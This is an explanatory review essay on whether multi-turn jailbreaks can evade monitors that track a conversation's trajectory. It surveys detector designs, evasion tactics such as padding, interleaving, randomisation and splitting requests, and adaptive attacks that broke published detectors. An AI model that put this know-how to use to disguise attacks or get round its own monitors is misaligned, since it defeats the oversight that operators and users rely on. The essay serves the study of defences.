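# Whether attackers can disguise a conversation from monitors that track its trajectory

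## How trajectory monitors work and what an adaptive attacker can change

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the refused material anyway. Early jailbreaks put everything into one message, but many newer ones are spread over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and each turn can look harmless on its own. Companies that run these models therefore use monitors, which are programs that inspect the messages and can block a reply, end the conversation or alert a person. A trajectory monitor, also called a dynamics-based monitor, judges a conversation by how it changes from turn to turn. An attacker who knows this may try to disguise the change, and researchers disagree about whether that can work.

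### Why one message at a time is not enough

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot that hosts a weekly riddle, and instructs it to keep the answer, "a lighthouse", secret. A filter checks each incoming message and blocks any that asks for the answer. A visitor asks whether the thing is a building, then whether it stands near water, then whether it gives off light, and after three replies knows the answer. The filter correctly allowed all three messages, since none of them asked for the answer.

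Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) review 45 multi-turn methods in *SoK*, and splitting a goal into pieces is only one of the routes they describe. In another, the early turns change how the model interprets the later ones. For example, a visitor might spend some time writing a seaside story with the chatbot and then ask it to name the building on the cliff, which now looks like part of the story. In their controlled experiments, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the turns than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries.

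In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) ran Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually, on 200 harmful objectives and confirmed 149 successes. A detector that scored each user message alone ranked a random successful attack above a random harmless conversation 50% of the time, no better than chance. It did worse when more of the history was joined together, and with longer stretches of text it tended to rank successful attacks below harmless conversations. The same detector did better on jailbreaks written by people, so its failure depends on the type of attack. A monitor evidently needs a better way to use earlier turns than joining them into one long text.

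### What a monitor can track

The material most accessible to a monitor is the text of the turns. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) converts each turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and feeds the embeddings in order to a neural network that updates its memory at every turn. The paper contrasts this with a sliding window, which holds only the last few turns, so an attacker can evade it by spreading the attack over more turns than it holds. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also encodes the turns separately, then classifies the conversation as a whole. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) builds the monitoring into the model itself. Before each reply, the model writes out the signs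 of manipulation in the dialogue so far, the cases for an innocent and a hostile reading, and a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determines whether it answers, answers with caution or declines.

A monitor can also track activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. These may reveal what a conversation is doing to the model even when the wording is innocent, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) and *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) both present monitors of this type. At each turn, *SafeDream* takes 3,584 activation values from one layer of an open model, condenses them to 69 numbers, and converts those into a risk score between 0 and 1.

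That risk score is a per-turn score, a number for how suspicious one turn looks. Per-turn scores can be added up over time whether they come from text or from activations. Yan and colleagues explain that the score of any single turn is weak and noisy, but during an attack the scores stay above their usual level turn after turn, and a running total makes this visible. They use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954. The total rises when a turn scores above the normal level for harmless conversation, falls when it scores below, never drops below zero, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a set limit. CUSUM is one scoring rule, a formula that combines per-turn scores into one score for the conversation, and other rules treat harmless turns quite differently.

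The method works only if the scores rise once an attack begins. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this condition on open models and found that it often fails. Although nobody had designed the attacks to evade the paper's CUSUM monitor, it raised an alarm in only 12.11% of successful jailbreaks, because splitting the request across turns had removed the rise that CUSUM accumulates.

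### A conversation as a path

An embedding or a set of activations is a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) uses 4,096 numbers to locate each message in a 4,096-dimensional space, where distances follow the same formula as on paper. Joining the points in order gives a path. *PsychoPass* plots every message from both the user and the model. Kulkarni records one point per user turn, after the model has processed the whole conversation so far, so each point reflects everything before it.

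A trajectory feature is a number computed from this sequence, and Kulkarni uses five. In the table below, vₜ is the vector at turn t, and ‖x‖ is the length of a vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The worked values are for an invented four-turn conversation with vectors (3, 0), (3, 4), (0, 4) and (−3, 0).

| Feature | Formula | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
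| Step length | dₜ = ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total path length | Cₜ = d₂ + d₃ + … + dₜ | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Mean step | Cₜ ÷ (t − 1) | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Change of pace | dₜ − dₜ₋₁ | none yet | −1 | +2 |
| Similarity to the last turn | (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) ÷ (‖vₜ‖ × ‖vₜ₋₁‖) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last step goes 3 to the left and 4 down, so its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The three steps add up to a total path of 12, so the mean step is 4. The similarity measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two points as seen from the origin and ignores their distance from it. It equals 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For turns 2 and 3 it is (3 × 0 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 4) = 16/20 = 0.8. For turns 3 and 4 the numerator is zero, so the similarity is 0.

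Ozmen and Majumdar add the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, which is 6 here, and its ratio to the total path length, 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. The ratio is near 1 when a conversation heads directly for its goal and low when it wanders. They also warn that total path length partly reflects the number of turns, since it grows whenever the conversation moves. A long, innocent chat can easily cover more distance than a short attack.

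In the usual design, a classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless conversations combines these features to estimate the probability of an attack. The monitor flags the conversation once that estimate passes a threshold.

### Measuring a monitor

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a monitor that starts from the highest per-turn score in a conversation and adds to it for signs of persistence, such as a large share of suspicious turns. The monitor flagged 534 of 588 attacks, a recall (or detection rate) of 90.8%. It also flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would have about 12,000 false alarms.

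Neither recall nor the false positive rate is very informative without the other. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) point out in *Conf-Guard* that a monitor could let no attack through by stopping every conversation at the start. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate and compare recall at that level. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses 5%, and 1% as a stricter setting closer to real deployment.

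The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as successful if at least one jailbroken reply reaches the user. For the model that Miah and colleagues trained, the rate averaged 14.5% over seven attack methods, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model. This rate can't be calculated from recall alone, because an attack that the monitor misses may still fail if the model refuses, and an attack that it flags may already have succeeded if the alarm came late. Yan and colleagues therefore count the turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful reply. Across three test sets, their alarms came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that reply.

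Observation scope is how much a monitor has access to at once. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors limited to one turn, monitors limited to one session (a single continuous conversation), and monitors that can link several sessions from one or more accounts. The scope limits what any formula can achieve. If the museum's visitor asked each of the three questions in a separate session, a single-session monitor would have three paths of one point each, and no steps to measure.

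### The attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define adaptive attackers as those who change their strategy to counter a defence's design and spend considerable resources doing so. Many published tests include no such attacker. Pratap and colleagues and *Beyond AUROC* both use existing jailbreaks without tuning them against the defence, and both say so. A monitor that fails such a test is weak, but passing doesn't show how well it would do against an adaptive attacker. The strength of an adaptive attacker depends on what they know, what feedback they get and how many tries they have.

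Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. Sheta and Masoudi assume an attacker who suspects that a detector exists but does not know its threshold. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the defence, including its internal scores. An experiment in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) shows how much this difference can matter for a detector of hostile instructions hidden in emails. Surrounding the attack with randomly chosen harmless emails did not lower recall, and choosing the lowest-risk emails had only a modest effect. Recall did fall when an attacker who knew the model selected the words that most reduced its risk score. The detector was linear, with a fixed weight for each word, and a more complex model might be harder to exploit this way.

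An attacker's knowledge of the monitor also undermines statistical guarantees. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold from a sample of attacks so that, in expectation, it blocks at least a chosen share of future ones. The proof allows an attacker to improvise within a conversation, but it assumes that future attack conversations come from the same pool as the sample. An attacker who studies the monitor and invents a new method breaks that assumption. When Zhang and colleagues tested strategies absent from the sample, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

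Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see its output scores, and those who see only the final text. Attackers can also learn from the monitor. They know they were caught if it blocks them immediately, but learn nothing at the time if it silently flags the attempt for later review. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of queries needed to attack a model is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks about whether the attack is succeeding, so doubling the leakage roughly halves the queries. The same logic should apply to a monitor that blocks visibly, although the experiments did not involve one.

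*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents that use tools, assumes an attacker who has a written description of the defence, can see behaviour such as which actions it blocked but not its internal states, and gets 200 attempts per task. Nasr and colleagues instead assume ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, not how much work it takes to break. In a multi-turn attack, the budget includes both the number of turns available within a conversation and the number of conversations. An operator who bans accounts after an alarm reduces the number of conversations.

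### Padding, interleaving and randomisation

An attacker can try to disguise a trajectory in three basic ways. Padding adds harmless turns before or after the turns that serve the attack. Interleaving places harmless turns between the attack turns. Randomisation varies the order, timing or subject of turns so that no regular pattern appears.

The four-turn path above shows that these moves can change the features in different directions. Padding it with a fifth turn that stays at (−3, 0) leaves the total path length at 12 but lowers the mean step from 4 to 3. Interleaving a return to the opening subject, at (3, 0), between the third and fourth turns raises the total from 12 to 18. An inserted turn can never shorten the path, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Swapping the second and third turns of the original path also lengthens it, to about 15.2. These calculations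 assume that each turn keeps its position wherever it occurs, which is true for embeddings of single messages but not for activations that reflect the whole conversation so far.

Sheta and Masoudi note that an attacker who steers a dialogue to lower a detector's score must also keep the context coherent and still draw out the unsafe reply. Tests in which researchers scatter harmless material at random therefore provide little evidence either way about adaptive attackers, who would choose the harmless turns themselves. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports one such test, in which attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions were mixed at random into ordinary conversations. The detector kept a recall of 98.00% to 99.11%, with false positive rates from 0.10% to 3.40%.

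### Three positions

Kulkarni's results support the view that a multi-turn attack has to move the conversation a long way to work, so an attacker who hides the movement gives up much of the attack. Nasr and colleagues provide the main evidence for the opposing view, that a determined attacker will get past any detector that has learned its rule from examples. They broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Miah and colleagues found that attackers needed extra effort for each success, which supports a third view, that a monitor can be worth running for this reason even though attackers sometimes beat it.

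## The case that an attack cannot hide its shape

A jailbreak succeeds when a model grants a request it would refuse if asked directly. The model computes its reply from its activations, so refusing and complying must correspond to different internal states. An attack over several turns has to move the model from one state to the other, and a monitor that reads activations can measure how far the model has moved. An attacker who wants a low reading must keep the model near its starting point, where it still refuses.

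Kulkarni goes further and argues that more elaborate attacks are easier to detect. An attack passes through phases, such as building trust, steering towards the forbidden subject and finally making the request, and each change of phase shifts the activations. A more elaborate attack has more phases, so it covers more distance. Kulkarni calls this pattern adversarial restlessness. It would reverse the usual situation in computer security, where extra care helps the attacker.

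For the argument to hold, attacks must move, harmless conversations must move less or in a recognisably different way, and attacks must be impossible without the movement that the monitor measures.

### How much the movement adds

Kulkarni used a large language model to generate 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. The test set has about 600 attacks of six kinds and 200 harmless conversations. The harmless ones cover the same subjects as the attacks, such as computer security, so that a monitor can't rely on subject matter alone. Each turn is labelled benign, adversarial or pivoting. A pivoting turn steers towards a harmful request without making one.

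For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the monitor reads 5,376 activation values at each turn. Its classifier uses decision trees and raises an alarm if the probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn. It detected 76.2% of the attacks using only the activations. Adding the five trajectory features raised detection to 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

Kulkarni then trained a separate classifier for each of four models from different developers. These detected 89 to 96% of the attacks, with false positive rates of 0.5 to 2.0%. A classifier trained on the five features from one model did little better than chance on average when applied to another, so an operator could not reuse one classifier for all four.

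The best support for the idea that manoeuvring exposes the attacker comes from a further 329 conversations with a longer steering phase, averaging 6.7 pivoting turns compared with 1.9 in the original set. The monitor flagged 66 to 83% of these attacks before the first openly adversarial turn, up from 22 to 26%. Some of the gain may simply come from the monitor having more chances to raise an alarm, since a single turn above the threshold is enough.

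Movement accounts for only part of the monitor's success. A classifier that used the five features without the activations caught 87 to 93% of attacks, but it also flagged 57 to 74% of harmless conversations. A simple limit on total path length caught 99 to 100% of attacks and flagged 29 to 62% of harmless conversations. Nearly all of these attacks therefore had long paths, as the argument predicts, but so did many harmless conversations. To reduce false alarms to a usable level, the monitor needs the activations themselves, which record where a conversation is, not how far it has moved.

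Kulkarni nevertheless concludes that detection depends on movement and hardly at all on content. This conclusion rests on a test with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. Removing the 1,000 most important features lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But more than 64,000 features remained, and Kulkarni describes the information in them as diffuse and redundant. The test therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that no small group of content features is essential.

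### Real conversations and unfamiliar attacks

The classifier that Kulkarni trained on generated conversations flagged 99.1% of the harmless chats in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Kulkarni therefore built a mixed training set of 2,625 conversations, adding 1,200 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 300 from SafeDialBench, a benchmark with seven attack strategies that the other sources lack. The model Qwen 2.5 32B had the best result on 1,797 held-out conversations.

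| Held-out conversations | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 95.5% | 2.0% |
| SafeDialBench | 100% | none in the set |
| Real (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| All together | 89.4% | 2.4% |

The combined detection rate mostly reflects the easier sources, because only 166 of the roughly 960 attacks in the test came from real users. For real conversations, Kulkarni gives a detection range of 47 to 71%. The false positive rates in the table are also hard to reconcile. Real chats make up about three quarters of the harmless conversations in the test, so a 5.4% rate on them should have pushed the overall rate well above 2.4%. An operator would be wise to expect a rate closer to 5.4%.

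Detection was lowest in long real conversations. The monitor caught 53 to 58% of attacks in conversations of up to ten turns, but only 31 to 42% in those of more than twenty. Kulkarni suggests this is because long harmless conversations also accumulate a lot of movement, which makes an attack stand out less. This result fits poorly with the claim that extra turns expose the attacker, although conversation length can distort such comparisons in several ways.

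The real "attacks" differ in kind from the generated ones. Kulkarni counted a turn as adversarial if an automated moderation filter had flagged it. On average, the first flagged turn came about a quarter of the way through a real conversation, compared with four fifths in the generated set. Many of these users were probably making opportunistic attempts, with no plan to steer the model. Poor detection of such attempts makes the monitor less useful to an operator, but it doesn't refute an argument about planned attacks.

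A more direct test of the argument is whether a monitor can recognise attacks from a source it never trained on. If every multi-turn attack leaves the same signature, it should. Kulkarni left out each source in turn:

- Without SafeDialBench, the monitor detected none of that benchmark's attacks.
- Without the real conversations, it flagged every real conversation, harmful or harmless.
- Without the generated conversations, it detected 18 to 55% of the generated attacks and flagged 12 to 48% of the harmless ones.

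The SafeDialBench result is the most damaging, since its conversations are deliberate multi-turn attacks and the monitor had trained on two other collections. These attacks may well have moved the model as far as other attacks did. But the monitor had evidently learned what attacks look like in particular collections, and a new strategy defeated it without any attempt at disguise.

### Movement in a chosen direction

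Total distance doesn't separate attacks from lively harmless conversations, but direction might. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested this idea on AI agents that hold private records, where the attacker is a user seeking information that they have no right to. Their monitor calculates the change in activations at each turn and counts only the part that lies along one direction, which it learns from labelled examples. The running score is

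Cₜ = ⟨v₁, w⟩ + ⟨v₂, w⟩ + … + ⟨vₜ, w⟩

where vₖ is here the change at turn k, w is the learned direction, and ⟨v, w⟩ is their dot product. The positions in between cancel out, so the score depends only on where the conversation began and where it is now. The four-turn path in the previous section ran from (3, 0) to (−3, 0). Its total length was 12, but its net movement to the left was 6 and its net movement upwards was 0.

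Das and Fioretto tested the method on 450 attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and 450 harmless conversations, holding out 40% for testing. On six different models, the monitor classified more than 80% of conversations correctly after three turns, and more than 90% at its best. No message in these attacks openly asks for anything forbidden, so this is good evidence that an attack can detectably change a model's internal state even when its text looks innocent. But accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show the false positive rate.

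They also ran live automated attackers against agents protected by the monitor, using attack styles that were not in its training data. The attackers could read the agent's replies but not its activations. With the alarm threshold at zero, the monitor flagged every attack in two of the styles, Crescendo and GOAT, within five turns. The monitor was slower with a threshold tuned on the training style, and on one model it took seven turns to flag them all.

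However, a direction learned for one kind of misuse can miss another. The learned directions for two privacy scenarios, one about insurance and one about scheduling, were almost at right angles to each other. A direction learned from general harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance scenario. Das and Fioretto therefore recommend a separate detector for each kind of misuse. An attacker with an unanticipated goal could move the model far without moving it along any direction the operator measures.

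### Removing the movement on paper

Kulkarni also tested what would happen if an attacker managed to reduce the movement. The test used stored activations from existing attack conversations. Kulkarni shifted the activations of each adversarial turn part of the way back towards those of the turn before:

v′ₜ = (1 − α)vₜ + αvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is again the position at turn t, and α is the share of the movement that the shift removes. For example, a step from (3, 0) to (3, 4) has length 4. With α = 0.8, the second point becomes (3, 0.8) and the length falls to 0.8. Kulkarni recalculated the five features from the shifted activations and ran the original classifier on them. Detection remained at 88 to 89% when 30% of the movement was removed. It fell below 50% only when α reached 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the model.

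Kulkarni argues that an attacker who suppressed so much movement would return the model to its harmless state and undermine the attack. The experiment supports only part of this. It shows how much movement the classifier needs to work, but nobody fed the shifted activations back into the model to find out whether it would still comply, so it doesn't show how much movement the attack needs.

The test also only simulates suppression, as Kulkarni acknowledges, and leaves out attackers who generate new messages to get past the monitor. Real messages would be unlikely to pull the activations back along a straight line. An attacker might find that no usable wording reduces the movement much, which would make the monitor stronger than the test suggests. Or some wording might change the activations in a way that the classifier handles badly, even without reducing the movement by 80%.

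The figure of 80 to 90% also applies only to an attacker who can alter just the openly adversarial turns. This favours the monitor, because the earlier turns keep their full movement and any one of them can still trigger the alarm. Kulkarni included two stronger attackers, one who also reduces the movement of the pivoting turns and one who reduces it at every turn after the first. Kulkarni calls the second unrealistic because it controls the whole course of the conversation, but a real attacker writes every user message and could plan the early ones with the monitor in mind.

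### Whether users control activations

Kulkarni expects activations to be harder to disguise than text because the attacker "cannot control the residual stream's response to accumulated context". The residual stream is the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The model computes its activations from the text of the conversation, and the user chooses much of that text, so the user can control the activations indirectly.

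The narrower claim that attackers have only clumsy control over the trajectory is more plausible. A user of a hosted chatbot can't read the activations, doesn't know how the classifier weighs them, and must still write messages that make sense and advance the attack. But the degree of control depends on the attacker's access. Anyone can download the four models in Kulkarni's experiments, so an attacker could privately examine the same model's activations, even without access to the operator's classifier.

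There is also evidence that some attacks already influence activations in the attacker's favour, though nobody designed them to. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined Crescendo and concluded that it works because its messages lack harmful context, which keeps the model's activations in the region associated with harmless requests. In some examples, the model's own earlier replies helped keep them there.

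This points to a gap in the original argument. The model refuses the direct request and grants the disguised one, so its internal state must differ between those two conversations, but that doesn't mean it must change much within the disguised one. The museum's riddle chatbot answers all three of the visitor's questions just as cooperatively, and the visitor never has to overcome a refusal. A monitor that measures the distance between turns has no access to the conversation in which the model would have refused.

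An attack may not need a long path either. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that Crescendo attacks often still work when condensed into a single turn. That leaves no path to measure, although a filter for single messages then receives the whole attack at once. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that about half of an attack's turns are enough, on average, to recover its result. Some of the movement in a recorded attack therefore comes from the attacker's search for something that works, though a monitor might still catch the attacker during that search.

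*HARC* (2026) found that two models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along nearly separate directions in some of their layers. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. If so, the model would still move from refusing to complying, but that move could be a small part of the total distance, and a monitor tuned to harmfulness could miss it.

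The argument is stronger if the monitor also reads activations while the model writes its answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracked three models this way. At the end of the user's prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless requests, so the disguise had worked up to that point. As the models wrote their answers, their activations drifted steadily out of the harmless region, and all three eventually crossed the alarm threshold. Kulkarni's monitor reads activations at the end of each user message, before the model replies, so it may miss the stage when movement is hardest to avoid. Even a monitor that reads during the reply could struggle with a split request, because each reply may be harmless on its own and dangerous only in combination with the others.

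### When the answers become enough

TurnGate, a monitor that Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, introduced, drops movement altogether. It asks at which turn the answers so far, together with the one that the model is about to give, become sufficient to cause harm. Shen and colleagues call this the closure turn. For a harmful goal g, they define it as

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

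where xₜ is the conversation up to turn t, including the reply that the model has drafted but not yet sent. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with the information in xₜ, and 0 otherwise. If the information never becomes sufficient, t* is infinite. In the museum, the closure turn is the third, when the chatbot confirms that the building by the water gives off light.

This target should be harder to disguise than movement because the monitor checks for what the attacker wants. A long path is a side effect of an attack, and an attacker may find a way to avoid it, but an attacker who never obtains sufficient information has failed. Harmless turns can change the path, but they don't remove that information. The visitor could ask twenty questions about the museum's opening hours between the three about the riddle, and the third answer would still complete the solution.

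A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't reliably tell whether the conversation is harmful, because the same three questions would be safe if the chatbot gave vague answers. TurnGate reads the draft reply before the user does and either passes or blocks it. In the experiments, a block ended the conversation.

The protection has limits even in principle. TurnGate isn't given the attacker's goal and has to infer from the conversation what the pieces might add up to. An attacker may also know some of the pieces already. A visitor who has worked out that the answer is a building by the water needs only one reply, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn depends on what the attacker already knows. The definition also covers only a single conversation, so it doesn't count pieces gathered elsewhere.

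### Training a monitor to find the closure turn

To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a known closure turn. They built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset from 400 harmful goals, half in chemistry and half in cybersecurity, with 20 conversations for each goal. An automated attacker pursued each goal against a commercial model, adapting to the replies and backing out of approaches that failed. After every reply, a second model judged whether the attacker had enough information to achieve the goal. A third checked that the information was sufficient at the marked turn but not one turn earlier.

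The dataset also has 8,000 harmless conversations, as many as harmful ones. The same automated system produced them by pursuing 400 innocent questions over several turns, and these questions share technical vocabulary with the harmful goals. Without such conversations, a monitor could score well by reacting to alarming words. TurnGate let through all of one of these conversations, about the sociology of drug trafficking, while three other monitors each stopped it at a different turn.

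TurnGate is a small language model with four billion parameters. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning. This second stage rewarded the model for blocking at the closure turn and for letting earlier turns pass. It penalised the model for blocking too early, missing the closure turn or stopping a harmless conversation. They kept all conversations about the same goal or question in the same part of the data, so the test used only goals and questions that were not in the training data. The table compares TurnGate with four alternatives.

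| Monitor | Attacks blocked at the closure turn | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Same model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
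| Llama Guard 3, a standard safety filter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of attacks in time. The model trained on whole-conversation labels stopped more, but raised more than twice as many false alarms. TurnGate's false positive rate of 16.6% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, although most ordinary conversations resemble an attack less closely than the harmless ones in this test.

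Half of TurnGate's successes were early blocks, made before the information was sufficient. Shen and colleagues give an early block partial credit equal to the turn of the block divided by the closure turn, so a block at turn 2 of an attack that closes at turn 4 scores 0.5. The published totals imply an average of about 0.46 for early blocks, which means they typically came less than halfway to closure. TurnGate must have been responding to signs of where the conversation was going, because there was not yet sufficient information to detect. An attacker may be able to disguise those signs, even if the closure turn is hard to hide.

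Wei and colleagues retrained TurnGate to find out whether it needed to learn from the later consequences of each decision. In the original training, the reward for a decision at turn 1 depends partly on what happens in all the turns that follow. In the retrained versions, the reward covered fewer turns, in one case only the current turn. After they adjusted the alarm threshold for each version, performance hardly changed. This is consistent with a monitor that relies more on what a conversation contains so far than on its long-term course.

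### Live and unfamiliar attackers

Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against a live attacker, using the same kind of automated system that had produced TurnGate's training data. The attacker received the actual replies and blocks, and could return to an earlier point and try another route. It succeeded on 26% of the harmful goals with one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% with five rounds. The strongest of the other monitors in that comparison allowed about 77%. The attacker adapted to being blocked, but nobody had designed it to exploit weaknesses in TurnGate.

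Performance also fell on unfamiliar subjects. A version of TurnGate trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version, and blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 2.6%. If TurnGate had learned to recognize sufficient information in any subject, its performance should have fallen less. Some decline is to be expected, though, because it is hard to tell when a set of chemical facts is complete without some knowledge of chemistry.

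When the live attacker was allowed all five rounds, TurnGate reduced the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories from other collections of harmful requests. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on the project's web page, *TurnGate*, that the largest reductions were 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. TurnGate brought no improvement for economic harm or, surprisingly for a monitor trained on cybersecurity, for malware and hacking. It also reduced successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro after training only on conversations with GPT-5.2, so it had not simply learned one model's style of reply.

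TurnGate still helped against a different automated attacker that uses several cooperating agents, but it helped less. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may have learned patterns in the simulated attacks they trained it on, and they suggest adding a wider range of attackers, including people.

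## The case that a determined attacker gets past any learned detector

Most of the monitors described so far learned to separate attacks from harmless conversations using labelled examples, and such monitors make mistakes on conversations outside their training data. The opposing argument is that some of the attacks a detector misses will work, and that an attacker who learns something from each attempt can search for them.

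Let E be the set of all conversations that obtain the forbidden result, and P the set of all conversations that the monitor lets pass. The attacker needs only one member of E ∩ P, the overlap between them. A test measures recall on a sample S of recorded attacks:

recall = 1 − |S ∩ P| ÷ |S|

Corll's monitor missed 54 of the 588 attacks in its sample. An attacker who worked out what those 54 had in common could send only attacks of that kind, and the monitor's recall against that attacker might be close to zero. Even a recall of 100% would only mean that the monitor caught every attack in the sample.

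The argument for trajectory monitors amounts to claiming that E ∩ P is nearly empty, because any attack that works must move the model. Designers of earlier defences were often just as confident. Much of the record of those defences comes from image recognition, where an adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a program misclassify it. Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers regularly broke published defences against such images with variants of simple, known attacks. Adding a detector did not solve the problem, because an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector together.

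They argue that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago. Most papers reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences of four kinds: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and checks that rely on a secret. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the rates rose above 90% for most of the defences when attackers adapted to each one.

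The four separate detectors are the closest to a conversation monitor. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on hostile and harmless text, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry. An automated search tried one text after another, using each result to improve the next attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues gave the search a considerable advantage by providing the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict after each attempt.

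The table compares this search with a fixed attack from the benchmark. The figures are rounded, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with each detector running.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
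| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard looks perfect against the fixed attack, but Nasr and colleagues distrust this kind of result. It was also the most resistant to the adaptive attack, but with it running, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without it. A version with fewer false alarms would probably let more attacks through.

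The GPT-5 Mini results are less one-sided. Model Armor lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 56%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. The rate with Protect AI was 81%, higher than with no detector, which may be because the Protect AI figures leave out some tasks that the detector made impossible. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

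In their tests of MELON, a defence that relies on a secret, keeping the design from the attacker helped somewhat but did not stop most attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge.

### People who did not know the defence

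Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants attacked agents protected by five of the defences, including Protect AI and PromptGuard, and nobody told them which defences were running. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions, and whether each attack had worked.

Each challenge was beaten by at least one human attacker. In the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The group's perfect score therefore overstates what a typical attacker can do alone.

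Most individual submissions failed. With PromptGuard running, between 1% and 24% of them succeeded, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how much practice they had. The competition shows that people could get past these defences without seeing the detectors' scores, but it doesn't show how much each defence slowed them down.

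### Padding a sequence to look normal

These detectors judge individual texts, but monitors that judge sequences have a longer history in computer security, where attackers began using padding more than twenty years ago. Programs make system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. An intrusion detector called pH learned which short runs of calls were normal for a program and looked for unfamiliar ones. An intruder who took over the program would usually produce a very unusual sequence.

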